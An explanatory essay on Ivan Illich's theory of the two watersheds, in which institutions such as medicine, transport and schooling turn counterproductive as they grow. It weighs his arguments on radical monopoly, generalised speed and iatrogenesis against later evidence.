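# Ivan Illich's two watersheds: when growth turns a tool against its purpose

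## What are the two watersheds?

The two watersheds are turning points in the growth of a large institution, such as a medical system, a school system or a transport network. The institution begins to deliver reliable, measurable benefits once it passes the first. After the second, its further growth does more harm than good to the people it serves. Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest turned social critic, set out the idea in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). His main example is medicine, which he thought had crossed the first watershed around 1913 and the second in the mid-1950s.

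### Illich and the 1973 book

Illich became a priest in 1950 and was soon quarrelling with the Church. David Cayley recounts in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him* that Illich compared it as an institution to General Motors and the Chase Manhattan Bank. Illich also opposed most American missionary work in Latin America, which he believed exported dysfunctional institutions and propped up a Church allied with corrupt governments. Rome put him through a formal inquisition in 1968. A year later the Vatican banned the Center for Intercultural Documentation (CIDOC), the institute he directed in Cuernavaca, Mexico. Illich withdrew from Church service and turned to education, medicine and law, institutions that he believed descended directly from the Church.

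CIDOC ran until 1976, and the book came out of its seminars. In the late 1960s the group studied schooling. By 1970 they had decided that compulsory schools could never provide universal education, and that newer techniques for mass-producing education would work better than schools but be worse for people. Illich published those findings as *Deschooling Society* (1971). The group then began to see schooling as a model for understanding other services, first compulsory health insurance and then public transport. Overproducing goods was already known to have unwanted side effects, and Illich and his colleagues concluded that services had similar limits to growth.

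Illich first wrote this down in Spanish, with his colleague Valentina Borremans, for a CIDOC meeting of Chilean socialists and other Latin Americans. The book took its final shape in a seminar in the summer of 1972, and he warned the participants that they would recognise their ideas, and often their words, in it. His definitions are sometimes loose, but he called the book a progress report and hoped that somebody would later state a general theory of industrialisation precisely.

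### Tools and convivial tools

Illich counts drills, syringes, cars and power stations as tools, but also factories and the systems that produce "education", "health" or "decisions". In *Tools for Conviviality: Argument, Insight, Influence*, the philosopher Carl Mitcham (1991) summarizes this meaning as any explicitly articulated rational structure, material or cultural. A hospital is therefore a tool in the same sense as a scalpel, and it makes sense to ask what either is for and whether more of it still serves that purpose.

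A convivial tool is one that anybody can easily use, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they have chosen. One person's use must not stop another from using it equally, and nobody should need a certificate to use it. Illich chose the word "convivial" against the advice of friends, knowing that it suggested tipsy company to English readers. He used it to describe a society in which modern technology serves people who deal with one another as citizens, instead of serving managers.

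Illich held that the distinction does not depend on how advanced the technology is, although hand tools pass the test more readily than machines. A hammer's owner can use it to build a crate or a barn, whereas, in Mitcham's example, a nail gun made for drywall is no use for shingles. Illich used the telephone to show that advanced technology can pass too. A caller needs no training or licence, can ring anyone they like, and decides what to say. The call depends on a huge engineered network, but the engineering does not dictate its purpose. Mitcham contrasts this with radio and television, where professionals do the programming and everyone else receives it.

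Illich wanted a balance that the members of each society would have to keep working out, not a ban on all large tools or all centralised production. He added that a convivial institution tends to become manipulative as it moves toward its second watershed. This remark connects the two halves of his theory, because it implies that a tool can lose its conviviality by growing.

### Medicine before and after

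Illich writes that around 1913, a patient with one of the standard diseases medicine then recognised began to have a better than even chance of getting a specifically effective treatment from a medical-school graduate. He adds that many shamans and herb doctors had always done as well or better with the local diseases they knew.

Illich gives no source for this. The remark closely resembles one usually credited to Lawrence J. Henderson, a Harvard physiologist and biochemist, about a random patient with a random disease who consults a doctor chosen at random. In *Source of "better than 50/50 chance of being cured or improved"?* (2008), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Stephen Goranson pointed to a 1964 article by Herman Blumgart in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which reportedly quotes the line with a date of 1910 to 1912. Another member of the list, Joel Berson,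 named Henderson and the year 1912 but had no text by Henderson to support this. The attribution is therefore plausible but second-hand. Illich's version puts the date slightly later and makes a narrower claim, since Henderson's patient could have any disease. None of these writers gives a count of patients, so the fifty-fifty figure is probably best taken as a doctor's aphorism about an era.

Illich then lists more concrete gains. Clean water lowered infant mortality, and rat control curbed the plague. Microscopes revealed the organism that causes syphilis, and the drug Salvarsan killed it, at a known risk of poisoning the patient. Diabetics could prolong their lives by treating themselves with insulin. Much of this was simple and cheap, and useful knowledge about diet, soap and fresh air spread widely, along with toothbrushes, Band-Aids and condoms. Doctors could measure their own efficiency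 for the first time, although Illich points out that they had devised the scales themselves. He finds it paradoxical that as the tools became simpler, the profession insisted harder on a monopoly over them and demanded longer training.

Illich attributed the great fall in death rates to changes in sanitation, farming, marketing and general attitudes to life. He thought medical discoveries sometimes guided the engineers, but doctors' own interventions only occasionally explained the improvement. He argued this much more forcefully in *Medical Nemesis* (1976), his later book on health care, where he called better nutrition by far the most important cause. By his figures, tuberculosis deaths in New York had fallen by almost half between 1812 and 1882, the year Robert Koch isolated the bacillus, and by more than nine-tenths before antibiotics became routine. He also reports that nearly 90 per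 cent of the decline in children's deaths from scarlet fever, diphtheria, whooping cough and measles between 1860 and 1965 came before antibiotics and widespread immunisation.

This concession is slightly at odds with the first watershed, because if doctors did so little to lower the death rate, it is unclear what began in 1913. Illich's answer in 1973 seems to be that medicine became useful to the individual patient. He says that its contribution to "individual health" in the early twentieth century can hardly be questioned, but he makes no such claim about whole populations.

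The second turn came after the Second World War. Side effects were by then plain to see, according to Illich, but doctors took time to recognise drug-resistant microbes, or genetic damage from prenatal X-rays, as new epidemics. By the mid-1950s it was evident that medicine was creating new kinds of disease. The term for such disease is iatrogenic, meaning that medical treatment or the medical system causes it. Illich then widens the charge a long way beyond drugs and X-rays:

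- Money went increasingly into prolonging sick lives, with patients in iron lungs or hooked up to kidney machines.
- Professionals pushed mothers, aunts and friends out of the care of the sick and the dying, so that demand for services grew faster than the system could meet it.
- People lost the right to declare themselves ill without a certificate.
- Those who had already consumed a great deal of costly care acquired a claim to more of it.

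Illich even counts the survival of more children into adolescence in poor countries as an unwanted by-product of medicine, because populations then outgrew what their surroundings and cultures could support. Few readers will accept this as a harm done by medicine, but it shows how much he includes besides bodily injury.

Illich says it is "not strictly necessary" to accept 1913 and 1955 as the dates of the two watersheds in order to see that medicine first began to verify its results and later used its scientific standing as an alibi for the damage it did. He thought education, the mail, social work, transport and civil engineering had followed the same course. In each, people at first applied new knowledge to a clearly stated problem and measured the improvement. Later, a professional elite cited that early success to justify demands on the whole society, in pursuit of a goal that the elite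 defined and kept revising.

### Three claims in one definition

Illich comes closest to a formal definition when he borrows two terms from economics. Marginal utility is the benefit that one more unit of something adds, and marginal disutility is the harm it adds. Illich says medicine approached its second watershed when "the marginal utility of further professionalization declined", at least as measured by the physical well-being of the largest number of people. It passed the watershed when marginal disutility increased, so that further monopoly by the medical establishment meant more suffering for more people.

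There are at least three different claims in the neighbourhood, and Illich slides between them:

1. Each addition to the institution brings less benefit than the one before.
2. Further additions do more harm than good.
3. The institution as a whole does more harm than good.

Illich makes only the first claim when he writes of declining marginal utility, and he makes the second when he writes of growing suffering. When he writes that professional medicine "became a major threat to health", or that traffic now takes up more of society's time than vehicles save, he is making the third claim or one very close to it. Neither the second claim nor the third follows from the one before it. A second helping of dinner usually gives less pleasure than the first without making anybody ill, and a person made ill by a third helping may still be much better off than one who had no dinner.

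In an invented example, an institution *x* units in size has a net benefit, the good it does minus the harm, of B(x) = 10x − x². The first unit adds 9 to net benefit, the next four add 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the sixth subtracts 1.

| Size (x) | Net benefit B(x) | Effect of adding one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | +3 |
| 5 | 25 | −1 |
| 7 | 21 | −5 |
| 10 | 0 | −11 |
| 12 | −24 | −15 |

Added benefit shrinks from the start, so the first claim is true at every size and is no reason to stop growing. The second claim becomes true at x = 5, where net benefit peaks at 25. This is the second watershed in the sense that matters most for policy. The third claim becomes true only beyond x = 10, the point where net benefit returns to zero.

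An institution that has grown to size 7 is past the second watershed, but its net benefit is still 21. Cutting it back to 5 would gain 4, while abolishing it would lose 21. A critic who proves that the last two units did harm has therefore made a good case for trimming the institution, but not for closing it. Even at 12, where abolition would be an improvement of 24, cutting back to 5 would be an improvement of 49. Net benefit is 21 at both 3 and 7, so someone who knows only the total cannot tell whether the institution ought to grow or shrink.

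The curve illustrates only the second watershed. It climbs from the first unit, but in Illich's history, medicine grew for a long time before it reliably helped anyone, so a curve for the first watershed would have to begin flat or even below zero. The formula also puts benefits and harms on a single scale. Illich denied that this was possible once medicine had passed its second watershed, because society has no "quantitative standards" for adding up illusion, loneliness, social control and prolonged suffering. Statistics can therefore confirm the first watershed, but placing the second requires judging how much those harms matter.

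Going by Illich's wording, *x* stands for professionalisation and monopoly rather than the amount of care people get. A country could therefore train many more healers while moving down his scale, and he believed one country had done so.

### China's barefoot doctors

According to Illich, the Medical College of Shanghai concluded in 1968 that the supposedly first-rate doctors it trained served minorities in the cities and ignored five million peasants. These doctors ran up large bills for routine laboratory tests and prescribed huge amounts of unnecessary antibiotics. Without a hospital or laboratory, they could do nothing for many patients except explain the disease.

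China responded by training lay people. Villagers took short courses when farm work was slack. They first dissected pigs, then studied laboratory tests, bacteriology, hygiene and acupuncture. After that they worked as apprentices to doctors or to colleagues who had already trained. These "barefoot doctors" kept their ordinary jobs but stepped away when a fellow worker needed help. They handled sanitation, immunisation, first aid, primary care and birth control. By the time Illich wrote, the same college was reporting one million competent health workers, and China intended to have one for every hundred people.

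Illich took this as proof that a society can suddenly reverse the direction of a major institution. But he warned that the change might not survive the ideology of unlimited progress, and that conventional doctors might absorb the barefoot doctors as part-timers at the bottom of a medical hierarchy. Three years later, he wrote in *Medical Nemesis* that barefoot medicine was losing its "makeshift, semi-independent, grassroots character" and merging into a single health-care technocracy.

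Illich admits in the same book that modern medicine had been so scarce in rural China that the recent additions contributed significantly to health, which weakens the example. Shanghai's city hospitals may have been past a second watershed, but the villages were nowhere near one. They were at the far left of the invented curve, where more of the tool helps. Scholars whom Jiong Tu cites in *The Lost Generation* (2016) describe the programme as a state project that extended the official medical system into the countryside, which is hardly a retreat from institutional medicine. China does support Illich's claim about convivial tools, that ordinary people can learn to use much of basic medicine within months. Tu credits these workers and their colleagues with a large part in reducing infectious disease and infant mortality and raising life expectancy during years of political turmoil.

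The programme did not last. Tu puts the number of barefoot doctors at about 1.5 million in 1975, covering 90 per cent of villages, and at just over 1.2 million in 1983. The collective farms had paid them in work points, the credits that members earned for their labour. When household farming replaced the collectives, the doctors lost that income and had their own plots to work. The government proposed certification exams in 1979 and replaced the name "barefoot doctor" with "village doctor" in 1985. Many barefoot doctors went into private practice or gave up medicine. In the Sichuan county where Tu did fieldwork in 2011 and 2012, one team of four had split up. One member had opened an orthopaedic clinic in town, another effectively ran a private clinic with his son, a third practised part-time alongside other business, and the fourth had become a primary-school teacher. Thirty-six former barefoot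 doctors from one town had petitioned the government for pensions.

Illich's warning about the hierarchy partly came true, but the loss of collective funding did at least as much damage as pressure from the profession. The illnesses had also changed. By the mid-1970s, infections were killing far fewer villagers than heart disease, cancer and stroke, which a few months' training does little to prepare someone to treat.

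The workforce has kept shrinking. *Push-pull-mooring model-based study of medical personnel's shift intention to rural areas* (2025) reports that there were 747,000 rural doctors at the end of 2020, after losses of nearly 50,000 a year. According to the 2022 yearbook it cites, 28.8 per cent of village doctors were 60 or older. Those who remain do more professional work than their predecessors did. According to *Improving rural doctors' professional competence* (2025), they keep health records, teach hygiene and prevention, and manage chronic disease, and programmes led by village doctors have significantly improved the control of high blood pressure.

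## How can more of a tool defeat its own purpose?

The formula for an invented curve determines where it bends, but in a real institution something has to cause further growth to do harm. Illich's most detailed accounts of what that cause might be are about transport and schooling.

### Slow trucks and fast roads

Illich dates transport's first watershed to the American Civil War period, when steam railways let ordinary people travel as fast as a royal coach and in more comfort than kings had known. He places the second almost a century later, when vehicles had "created more distances than they helped to bridge".

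Illich's favourite example is Mexico. In the 1930s, under President Lázaro Cárdenas, dirt roads reached the villages, and within a few years about 80 per cent of the population had access to motor transport. Heavy, simple trucks came by now and then at well under 20 miles an hour, with passengers on wooden benches nailed to the floor and merchandise behind them and on the roof. Over short distances the truck was no better than walking, but anybody could now cross the country in a few days, and a man who used to walk his pig to market could ride there with it.

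After 1945 the money went into highways between a few major centres. Cars and specialised lorries sped along them, while all-purpose trucks remained only in the mountains and swamps. In most areas, peasants whose taxes helped pay for the highways now took a bus to market to buy packaged goods, or sold their pigs to a trucker who worked for a meat merchant.

Illich cites research in two states which found that less than one per cent of people travelled more than fifteen miles in any one hour during 1970. In a companion essay, *Energy and Equity* (1973), he gives the distance as ten miles and names the states as Guerrero and Chiapas. Either figure shows how few Mexicans used fast transport, but without a figure from the 1930s for comparison, it cannot show that anyone had become less mobile. Illich even mentions in the essay that the third-class bus still took the farmer and his pig to market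 together. The loss he describes presumably affected districts near the new highways, and hardly affected the hills.

### Radical monopoly

Fast vehicles can take up more of people's time by moving destinations apart. Once there are ambulances, planners can put the clinic farther away than a parent can carry a sick child, and the doctor stops making house calls. Vehicles also take up space that slower travellers were using. Thailand filled in major canals to build roads, and many families lost the independence that their rice boats had given them. Most people also spend working hours earning the money to pay for these vehicles and roads.

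The growth of a tool often benefits some people and harms others. In Bombay, a few car owners could reach a provincial capital in a morning, while their cars held up thousands of bicycles and pedicabs downtown.

When one type of product crowds out every other way of meeting a need, Illich calls it a radical monopoly. An ordinary monopoly is much milder. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water or beer, and the monopoly would become radical only if nothing but Coke could quench thirst. By this standard, cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles whether people drove Fords or Chevrolets, because they could hardly get about on foot or by bicycle. Illich thinks public ownership would not help, because free high-speed buses for all would leave everybody just as dependent on transport.

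A radical monopoly can arise without a conspiracy. Many Latin Americans walked perfectly well barefoot or in sandals made by local artisans. Then some countries began to refuse barefoot people access to schools, jobs and public services, and shoes became a necessity without any plotting by shoemakers. A radical monopoly can also arise without willing supporters. Illich observes that many more people are against cars than are against driving them, because each driver thinks one more car does negligible harm.

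### The 1,600 hours

The best-known passage in *Energy and Equity* is a piece of arithmetic. By Illich's count, a typical American man gives his car upwards of 1,600 hours a year and gets 7,500 miles out of it. That is about 4.7 miles an hour, a brisk walk. The hours include:

- driving, and sitting in the car while it idles
- parking it and looking for it afterwards
- working to pay the deposit and the monthly instalments
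- working to pay for petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines.

Illich leaves out time spent in hospitals, traffic courts and garages, or watching car advertisements. He adds that people in countries without a transport industry walk at about the same speed and spend 3 to 8 per cent of their society's time on traffic, compared with 28 per cent in America.

Illich doesn't break down the 1,600 hours, and they look too high. Suppose the man averages 25 miles an hour, so that he drives for 300 hours, and spends another 100 on parking. He must then spend the remaining 1,200 hours working to pay for the car, which is 60 per cent of a 2,000-hour working year. Yet in *Tools for Conviviality* Illich puts transport of every kind at 23 per cent of American spending. If the car took 23 per cent of the man's pay, he would work 460 hours for it, and his speed would be nearly 9 miles an hour.

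That would still be slow for a car capable of 70 miles an hour. But a corrected figure would still be an average over all the man's driving, which is a more serious flaw. Illich's thesis is about added speed. He claims that travel starts to take more of everybody's time once some vehicle in the system exceeds about 15 miles an hour. An average cannot show this, just as the total benefit of a hospital system doesn't show what its newest wing is worth.

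### Does going faster waste time?

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French engineer and philosopher who worked with Illich, did the sum more carefully. He and a colleague published the results in *Le Monde* in 1974, and Dupuy explained them in an appendix to the 1975 French edition of the essay, Illich's *Énergie et équité*. He added up a year's spending on a car, divided it by the owner's hourly income to turn it into hours of work, and added the hours of travel and upkeep. Dividing the year's distance by this total gives what he called the generalised speed. These are his results for France in 1967, in kilometres an hour:

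| Traveller | Bicycle | Citroën 2CV | Simca 1301 | Citroën DS 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager, Paris | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Office worker, medium-sized town | 13 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Semi-skilled worker, medium-sized town | 13 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Farm worker, rural district | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The bicycle ranks first or ties for first in every row, and the bigger cars do worst. The gap is widest for the lowest paid, who work longest to pay for each kilometre.

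The economist Frédéric Héran examined this reasoning in *Automobile versus bicyclette. Illich et la vitesse généralisée* (2014). Take a trip of *d* kilometres at a speed of *V*. It lasts *d*/*V* hours. If each kilometre costs *k* and the traveller earns *w* an hour, paying for the trip takes another *kd*/*w* hours. Divide the distance by the sum of the two, and *d* cancels out:

generalised speed = 1 / (1/*V* + *k*/*w*)

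As *V* increases, the generalised speed keeps rising, but by less and less, towards a ceiling of *w*/*k*. Héran concludes that driving faster always benefits the driver, and that the formula by itself contains no threshold of the kind Illich wanted.

This holds only while the cost per kilometre stays the same, and faster vehicles usually cost more. For somebody who earns €13 an hour, going from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 18 seconds on each kilometre, which is worth 6.5 cents. The faster car saves time overall if it costs 5 cents more per kilometre, but loses time if it costs 8 cents more. The point at which more speed starts to lose time therefore depends on prices and wages.

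Air travel provides an example of each kind. In *Économie de la vitesse* (2017), the transport economist Yves Crozet calculates the generalised speed of a return flight from Paris to New York, counting both the hours in the air and the hours worked to pay for the ticket. For a French worker on the minimum wage in about 2001, a Concorde ticket cost about €12,000, or some 2,000 hours' pay, so although the plane flew at 2,000 kilometres an hour, its generalised speed was about 6. An ordinary jet flew at 800 kilometres an hour and cost €600, which gave a generalised speed of 104. Even for a passenger earning twenty times the minimum wage, Concorde was slower by this measure, at 113 kilometres an hour compared with 600 for the ordinary jet.

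Rising wages have also made Dupuy's table out of date. Héran estimates that real hourly pay in France rose by 150 per cent between 1967 and 2012, while the cost of driving a kilometre rose by only 30 per cent. Over those years the generalised speed of the average car rose from 14.4 to 22.6 kilometres an hour, and the bicycle's from 12.2 to 13. Héran also faults the original study for pricing every car as new, when most buyers get theirs second-hand. The old result can still hold in city traffic. Crozet finds that a minimum-wage driver averaging 20 kilometres an hour in Paris has a generalised speed of 13.3, no better than a cyclist's.

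### Farther in the same time

Illich predicted that a society would spend more and more time on transport as its vehicles got faster. According to Crozet, this did not happen. The average American covered about 4 kilometres a day in 1880 and nearly 80 by the end of the twentieth century, but the time people spend travelling each day has stayed roughly constant. Transport researchers call this Zahavi's conjecture, after Yacov Zahavi, who also found that households spend a steady share of their budgets on travel. If both travel time and the budget share are steady, the total time people spend travelling and working to pay for travel cannot be growing as Illich predicted.

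The same research also supports Illich's point that faster vehicles have not given people any time back. Travellers have used almost all the gain in speed to go farther, so the dispute is about what the extra distance is worth. Many economists think it is worth a lot, since a worker who can reach more employers is more likely to find a suitable job. Héran replies that people make no more trips than they used to, and that a distant shop is no more useful than a near one. He adds that people on the urban fringe travel faster than people in the centre but can reach only a third to a half as many destinations in a given time.

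Dupuy's own defence of the calculation also depends on distance. Some readers of *Le Monde* objected that his figures must be wrong, because their cars saved them a great deal of time every day. Dupuy agreed that they did, since homes, shops and jobs were already far apart and no driver could change that alone. But he asked his readers to imagine making the same trips by bicycle. A motorist who gives four hours a day to the car might spend half an hour driving and three and a half hours earning the money to pay for it. A cyclist might need only three and a half hours in all, but would spend three of them riding. Dupuy argued that people would not put up with that for long and would insist on living closer to things. The car makes the distances bearable because most of the time it takes is hidden in the working day.

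Dupuy blamed this layout on land prices and the size of cities and firms, not on cars alone. He thought fast transport removed the limits on these forces. This is a better argument than the 1,600-hour calculation, although it depends on a city that nobody has observed, and he presented it as a hypothesis for others to investigate. It also fits the conclusion of Héran, who rejects the calculation but keeps the idea of radical monopoly. Héran thinks there is a best speed once noise, danger and lost space are counted against higher speeds. He puts it at around 30 kilometres an hour in towns, but admits that it is practically impossible to calculate there.

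### Schooling

Illich thought schools had done to learning what cars did to walking, beginning with a change in how learning was defined. People have always learned their mother tongue or how to care for a baby from ordinary life, and gone to a teacher for things like mathematics. He says the idea that everyone needs a general treatment called education is no older than the Reformation. He traces it to John Amos Comenius, a seventeenth-century Moravian bishop who wanted schools to "teach everybody everything" in seven or twelve grades. Comenius borrowed his language from alchemists, who hoped to turn base matter into gold in twelve stages and, though they always failed, found new reasons to try again each time.

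Once people think of learning as something schools produce, officials can count it in years and certificates, and anyone who learned elsewhere counts as "uneducated". Employers then reserve the scarcer jobs for people with more schooling. According to Illich, people in New York with less than twelve years of school tended to be unemployable. A pupil who leaves early therefore becomes a dropout, and Illich even says that less than four years of schooling is worse than none. Whatever the teacher is teaching, pupils also learn from the school routine that more hours in class make a person more valuable.

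All this creates demand for more schooling. New products add to it, since only trained mechanics can repair the latest Ford, and accountants must retrain for each generation of computers. People also lose other ways to learn. Latin American squatters could have built sound houses cheaply and learned the skills as they built, but they could not get a permit without a plan signed by an architect.

Part of this argument holds even if schools teach well. Suppose ten people want three good jobs, and employers choose the applicants with the most schooling. If all ten stay in school for two more years, the same three people get the jobs. Each had a good reason to stay, because anyone who left alone would have had the least schooling and been considered last. As a group they gain only what they learned in those two years, and how much that is has to be measured.

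Illich's evidence on learning itself is weaker. He notes that high-school graduates bought fewer non-technical books per head as more people graduated, but this could easily happen without schools doing any harm if the new graduates came from families that read less. When teachers pointed to half-empty libraries as proof that people will not learn on their own, Illich answered that schools had trained people to wait for a teacher. That answer proves little, because he could also have used full libraries to support his case. He also says that schools have crossed their second watershed because more elaborate programmes have less marginal utility, but by his own definition, lower marginal utility shows only that they are approaching it.

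Even so, schooling and transport go wrong in much the same way. Each begins with a real success, though Illich describes the success of schools more vaguely than that of railways. Specialists take charge of the need and redefine it, so that mobility comes to mean the speed of vehicles and learning comes to mean certified years of schooling. People then lose the means to meet the need themselves, and eventually the skill. When the results disappoint, people can think of no remedy except more of the same, such as another lane or another grade. Illich summed this up as "The cure for bad management is more management." People's loss of their own abilities explains most of this pattern. If they could still walk to work, or get work without a diploma, a disappointing institution would lose customers and shrink.

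### Six threats, and why frustration comes first

Illich lists six threats that industrial growth poses after the second watershed. Growth can ruin the physical environment. Radical monopoly can take away people's ability to do things for themselves. Overprogramming, or constant instruction and management, can deaden their imagination. Polarisation can concentrate power until most people have no real part in politics. Enforced obsolescence can make the past useless as a guide, including the precedents that law depends on. The sixth is frustration, when people have to keep using a tool that no longer gives them what they wanted.

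Frustration sets in at a lower level of power than the other five because much less damage is enough to cause it. The others endanger survival or liberty, whereas a tool frustrates its users as soon as its drawbacks for them outweigh its benefits. Illich says that tools have "an optimal, a tolerable, and a negative range". He does not say where each range ends, but a tool in the tolerable range is presumably more powerful than is ideal but still worth having. A society could ban supersonic aircraft to protect the environment, air travel to prevent polarisation, and cars to prevent radical monopoly. To prevent frustration, it might also have to ban fast public transport, since Illich thought commuting began to bring negative returns at speeds much above a bicycle's. He also says this balance is more subjective than the others. How much an hour in traffic matters depends on what else people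 would like to do with it, so he left the limit to political decision.

However, frustration probably can't come before radical monopoly. People who find that a car takes more time than it saves can sell it, unless they can no longer reach their jobs and shops on foot. Illich says that a frustrated user eventually gives up the tool or goes mad. If giving it up is easy, few people will stay frustrated for long.

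Illich later called this kind of failure counterproductivity. It became a central term in *Medical Nemesis* (1976), which has a chapter called "Specific Counterproductivity". In the matching part of the 1973 book, he writes of frustration and negative returns. The later term distinguishes this failure from ordinary side effects. Exhaust fumes are a side effect, but a transport system is counterproductive when it is meant to save commuters time and makes them lose it. Illich's colleague Jean Robert applied the term to cars in *El tráfico automóvil, radiografía de la contra-productividad industrial*, an essay addressed to the "auto-immobilised", whom he diagnosed with an acquired loss of mobility.

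## Did medicine and schooling pass the second watershed?

An American born in 1955, the year Illich chose for medicine's second watershed, could expect to live 69.6 years. By 2024, life expectancy had risen to 79.0 years, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. That gain is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with a medical system that does more harm than good overall. Illich credited earlier gains to better food and cleaner water, and people might have lived longer since 1955 even if medicine did net harm.

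### Who gets the credit for longer lives?

Some of Illich's medical claims are specific enough to check. In *Medical Nemesis* he reported that the life expectancy of adult American men had begun to fall and would probably fall further. Of every 100 men who turned 45, ten died before 55, compared with roughly five today.

A fall in deaths from heart disease accounts for much of that improvement. Earl Ford and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000* (2007), calculated that 341,745 more adults would have died of coronary disease in 2000 if the death rates of 1980 had persisted. For each treatment they combined the benefit seen in trials with the number of patients who received it, and they did much the same for changes in smoking, cholesterol and other risk factors. Treatment explained about 47 per cent of the fall and changes in risk factors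 about 44 per cent. These figures are approximate because they assume that ordinary patients benefit as much as volunteers in trials, but the error would have to be very large for medicine to have contributed nothing. Expensive surgery and angioplasty for chronic angina contributed only about 5 per cent.

Illich was also confident about blood pressure treatment. He accepted that drugs helped the few patients with the malignant form, but wrote in *Medical Nemesis* that for another 10 to 20 million Americans the risk of serious harm far outweighed any proven benefit. In 1979 the Hypertension Detection and Follow-up Program published a trial of nearly 11,000 people. Researchers randomly assigned half to special clinics for systematic drug treatment and sent the rest to their usual doctors. Over five years, 6.4 per cent of the clinic group died, compared with 7.7 per cent of the others. Among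 people with mildly raised pressure, whom Illich thought doctors were overtreating, the figures were 5.9 and 7.4 per cent. The clinics also gave patients more attention of every kind, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference, but Illich's prediction of net harm was wrong.

Bunker (1997), in *Ivan Illich and the Pursuit of Health*, pointed out that nobody questioned medicine's value fifty years earlier, when it had few effective treatments. By the time Illich attacked medicine, doubts had spread among clinicians too. By 1997, Bunker thought it was clear that medicine contributed greatly to health.

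### What does more care add?

Patients can owe their lives to medicine and still get nothing from its latest expansion, so trials that vary the amount of care are a better test of Illich's claim about growth than medicine's overall benefit.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran the most famous health insurance experiment between 1974 and 1982. It randomly assigned about 2,750 families to different insurance plans. Some received all their care free, while others paid part of each bill, up to 95 per cent, until they reached a yearly limit. Families on the 95 per cent plan used about 30 per cent less care than those with free care, yet on average they were just as healthy on most measures. The main exceptions were poor people with high blood pressure. Free care lowered their blood pressure, and among those at greatest risk it cut the estimated chance of dying by about a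 tenth.

So the extra care had little measurable benefit for most of the families. But if it had done net harm, the people who got it free should have ended up sicker, and they didn't.

Oregon provided another test in 2008, when the state held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. *The Oregon Experiment* (2013), by Katherine Baicker and colleagues, compared winners and losers about two years later, interviewing and examining more than 12,000 people. Coverage led to more doctor's visits and more diagnoses of diabetes. It had no statistically significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out useful improvements. It reduced the rate of depression by about 9 percentage points and nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills.

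Neither experiment was large enough to show much about deaths, which are rare among people under 65. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (2021), by Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin, used a larger one. The American tax authority had sent letters about insurance to 3.9 million households, chosen at random from a larger group that had paid a penalty for going without it. The households that were not sent letters served as a comparison. Among people aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death over the next two years for every 1,648 who were sent a letter. Most recipients did not change their insurance, so the benefit to those who did was presumably much larger. In *Saved by Medicaid* (2025), Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer studied 37 million low-income adults, comparing states that expanded Medicaid with states that did not. They estimated that gaining coverage cut a person's risk of death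 by about a fifth.

However, people without insurance, like China's villagers, have too little medicine, so more care helps them. Illich was more worried about people who already had plenty, and for them the evidence is mixed. Elliott Fisher and colleagues reported in 2003 on nearly a million elderly Americans who had suffered a broken hip, bowel cancer or a heart attack. Patients in the highest-spending regions received about 60 per cent more care than those in the lowest-spending, and they died at the same rate or slightly faster. Joseph Doyle and colleagues found the opposite for emergencies in 2015. They compared neighbours whom different ambulance companies happened to take to different hospitals, and the patients who went to costlier hospitals were more likely to survive the year. Their method is better at ruling out hidden differences between patients, but it covers only emergencies.

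The best evidence that added care can kill comes from particular treatments. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because these predict sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who received two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who received a placebo. Opioid painkillers did far more damage. American doctors prescribed them much more freely from the 1990s, and the overdose epidemic began with those prescriptions. More than 700,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2022, although illegal heroin and fentanyl caused most of the later deaths.

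Hospitals still often injure patients. David Bates and colleagues, in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found at least one harmful event in 23.6 per cent of them. They judged just under a quarter of these events preventable. Seven patients died, or one in 400. In *Medical Nemesis*, Illich wrote that a typical research hospital harmed one patient in five and killed one in 150. The definitions differ too much to prove that hospitals have become less deadly, but half a century of reform has evidently not made injuries rare. Counting injuries leaves out the benefits of treatment, though, since a patient whose wound becomes infected after an operation may have died without the operation.

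So parts of medicine have grown past the point where more care does harm, and much other care does little good. But nothing in these studies suggests that medicine as a whole causes more deaths than it prevents.

### Clinical, social and cultural harm

Illich would have said this misses most of the point. *Medical Nemesis* divides iatrogenic harm into three kinds. Clinical iatrogenesis is injury or illness that treatment itself causes, such as drug side effects and unnecessary surgery. It also includes harm from tests and treatments that doctors order to protect themselves from lawsuits. BJGP Life's *Ivan Illich's Medical Nemesis at 50* notes that it is probably the best known of the three and the one Illich discusses least.

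Social iatrogenesis is the harm caused by the way society organises health care. In *Medical Nemesis* Illich describes homes that have become unfit for birth, illness or death. He also thought medicine turned political complaints into private ones. A worker whose job makes him ill gets a diagnosis and time off, when he might otherwise have joined a fight to change the job.

In cultural iatrogenesis, the deepest of the three kinds of harm, people lose the ability to face pain, weakness and death for themselves and come to depend on specialists to manage every discomfort. Illich thought the three kinds reinforced one another, because each new remedy for medical damage created more dependence on medicine. He named this loop after Nemesis, the Greek goddess who punished human presumption, or hubris. The physiologist David Horrobin titled his book-length reply *Medical Hubris* (1978).

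The claim about politics drew the objection that a diagnosis can supply evidence for a protest as well as an excuse to stay at home. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books cited phossy jaw, a disease of workers in nineteenth-century match factories. Doctors could do little for the victims, but their knowledge of the disease helped to reform the factories.

Mortality figures cannot settle these arguments. A man who lives to 85 counts as a success in a life table even if he dreads every symptom and dies among strangers. The opioid epidemic is perhaps the best modern case for Illich's view of pain, since doctors and drug companies encouraged patients to expect relief from a pill. But deaths from the epidemic show the harm the pills did, not whether those patients' grandparents had borne pain any better.

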